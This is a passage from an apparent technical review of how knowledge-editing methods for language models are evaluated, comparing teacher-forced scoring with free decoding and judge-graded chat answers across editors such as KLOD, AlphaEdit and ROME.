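| KLOD, threshold 100% | – | 99.6 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

For the fine-tuning editors, the gap on the original prompts has almost disappeared. The induction argument implies only that their answers will begin correctly, but the answers also stop correctly, at a full stop or line break, nearly every time. In the WILD experiments, by contrast, FT-M on a bare question got every answer token right and then usually failed because the model kept writing. The use of a chat-trained model may have helped here, as may CounterFact's prompts, which are unfinished sentences that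 naturally end in a full stop after the answer.

The paper concludes that its main findings don't depend on teacher forcing. The fine-tuning editors rank in the same order on paraphrases under teacher forcing and free decoding, but AlphaEdit drops from second to fourth of the five. Its 3.6-point lead over LocFT-BF under teacher forcing disappears in free decoding, where it trails by 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 cases.

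This check is also easy to pass on CounterFact. Before editing, the model's match ratio with the new answers is only 0.9%, compared with 26.0% on zsRE, so the model gets very little credit from the wording of the answers alone. The prompts stay the same too, so the check omits the change that caused most of AlphaEdit's drop in GLIME's tests on Qwen. The same check on zsRE in the chat format would be much harder to pass.

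More importantly, the check omits locality, the main advantage claimed for KLOD. Under teacher forcing, KLOD keeps 44.8% of the model's pre-edit predictions on CounterFact's unrelated questions, while LocFT-BF and OVERTONE keep less than 2%. The paper leaves out a free-decoding version because comparing answers with the dataset's references would measure something else. That is a fair reason not to use the references, but the researchers could have compared the model's free answers before and after editing. On the general benchmarks they report, KLOD averages 60.8% and the other two about 42%, which supports the claim that KLOD does less damage.

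LocFT-BF, OVERTONE and KLOD train on all 3,000 edits together and return to each fact several times, whereas AlphaEdit works through the edits in batches of 100. The paper calls the edits sequential, but they are not sequential in the usual sense. The near-perfect scores apply when a maintainer has all the corrections in advance.

### A graded judge for chat answers

Classical editors can also look better in free text than older tests suggest. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* puts questions to edited models in the ordinary chat format. Each question needs the edited fact as one step towards a different answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, grades the reply from 0 to 5 for factuality, meaning agreement with the new fact, and separately for fluency. The paper converts the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, probably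 with each edit made to a fresh model:

| Editor | Success on the edit prompt | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.3 | 6.4 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 49.6 | 70.8 |
| MEND | 98.9 | 43.0 | 63.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 65.8 | 90.2 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 60.8 | 89.4 |

The four editors get nearly the same score on the usual success measure, but their factuality scores differ by up to 23 points. Grading fluency and factuality separately also helps with the repetition problem, since a tester can mark a clumsy answer down for fluency and still credit the fact.

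ROME's 65.8 is an average of grades, not the percentage of answers that were right. The judge gave full marks to 56.7% of the answers and zero to 24.2%. The researchers also had people rate outputs, and they report that these ratings agreed closely with the judge's. This is reassuring about this judge and these instructions, but another judge would need its own check.

The paper criticizes teacher forcing because it can make an edit look worse than it is. EasyEdit tests follow-up questions, which it calls portability, with prompts like "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", which the model must complete with the answer immediately. A chat model usually works through the intermediate fact first, as the Qwen model edited with ROME did in 81.3% of its correct answers.

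Reasoning can also make a model return to the old fact. EtCon's tests ask for step-by-step reasoning. Before consolidation, FT-M and AlphaEdit score below 35% on these tests in every case except AlphaEdit on CounterFact with Llama, which scores 61.0%. Those models had received 1,000 edits, which may have damaged their ability to use what they had learned. No paper here tests the same edited model with and without a request to reason, so the conflict remains unresolved.

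### Should teacher forcing remain the main measure?

Teacher forcing is usually defended on the grounds that it takes little compute, which is mainly an argument against using judges. Gu and colleagues needed less than two minutes to score free output by exact match. KLOD's check needs at most 32 tokens for each of 500 edits and their paraphrases, which is negligible compared with hours of consolidation.

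Partial credit isn't unique to teacher forcing either, since a graded judge can give it on free text, though this takes more resources. Teacher forcing ranked AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit in the same order as the other two scores did, and it mostly agrees with KLOD's check. However, it fails when comparing GLIME with AlphaEdit, where the difference matters most to someone choosing an editor. It also does little to distinguish editors that all score above 99%.

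The objection that teacher-forced scoring can't detect drift applies to the match ratio, which doesn't show how far an answer would stray after its first error. But probabilities from the same teacher-forced run can reveal a different kind of drift. On CounterFact's edit prompts, *KLOD* measures how much the relative probabilities of the tokens other than the answer token change at each answer position. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.147 for KLOD and 8.967 for LocFT-BF, although both have match ratios above 99%.

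Teacher forcing is worth keeping as a development tool, preferably with probabilities and a score that requires every token to be right. A tester can run it on several prompt formats with little compute and find many failures before generating any text. It should not be the basis for the main reported success rate, because it leaves out parts of the response that a user sees.

Papers proposing new editors still differ in how they score edits. EtCon's results use only freely decoded text scored by a judge. The GLIME paper reports both kinds of score, and the KLOD paper puts free decoding in an appendix. The success scores of SUIT and Moir described earlier still come from teacher forcing, and HoReN decodes freely but keeps the output to the length of the gold answer. Software is no longer much of an obstacle, since EasyEdit now offers WILD alongside its original scoring. However, *Generalizable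 Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that EasyEdit's portability test uses teacher forcing.

### One editor, several scores

Results from different papers are still not comparable under free decoding. AlphaEdit's success rate on zsRE with a Llama 3 model is 84.4% in Gu and colleagues' judged test, 53.8% in the GLIME paper and 18.7% in EtCon. For FT-M on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues report 75.3% under WILD, even with the old training schedule, while Li and colleagues report 16.6%. Both tests use a judge to score the full output, so the request for step-by-step reasoning is a likely cause of the gap, along with differences in the editing.

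In each of these papers, the researchers also test their own editor against other editors that they set up themselves. Li and colleagues run the other editors with default settings, and the KLOD researchers didn't tune OVERTONE separately for each dataset or model. Neither choice is unusual or improper, but default settings that suit one model may make an editor fail on another.

The number of edits can also greatly affect an editor's score. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with edits made in batches of 100, *KLOD* reports a teacher-forced reliability for AlphaEdit of 82.1% after 500 edits, 88.1% after 1,000 and zero after 3,000. Li and colleagues, who make one edit at a time, find that it is already zero after 1,000.
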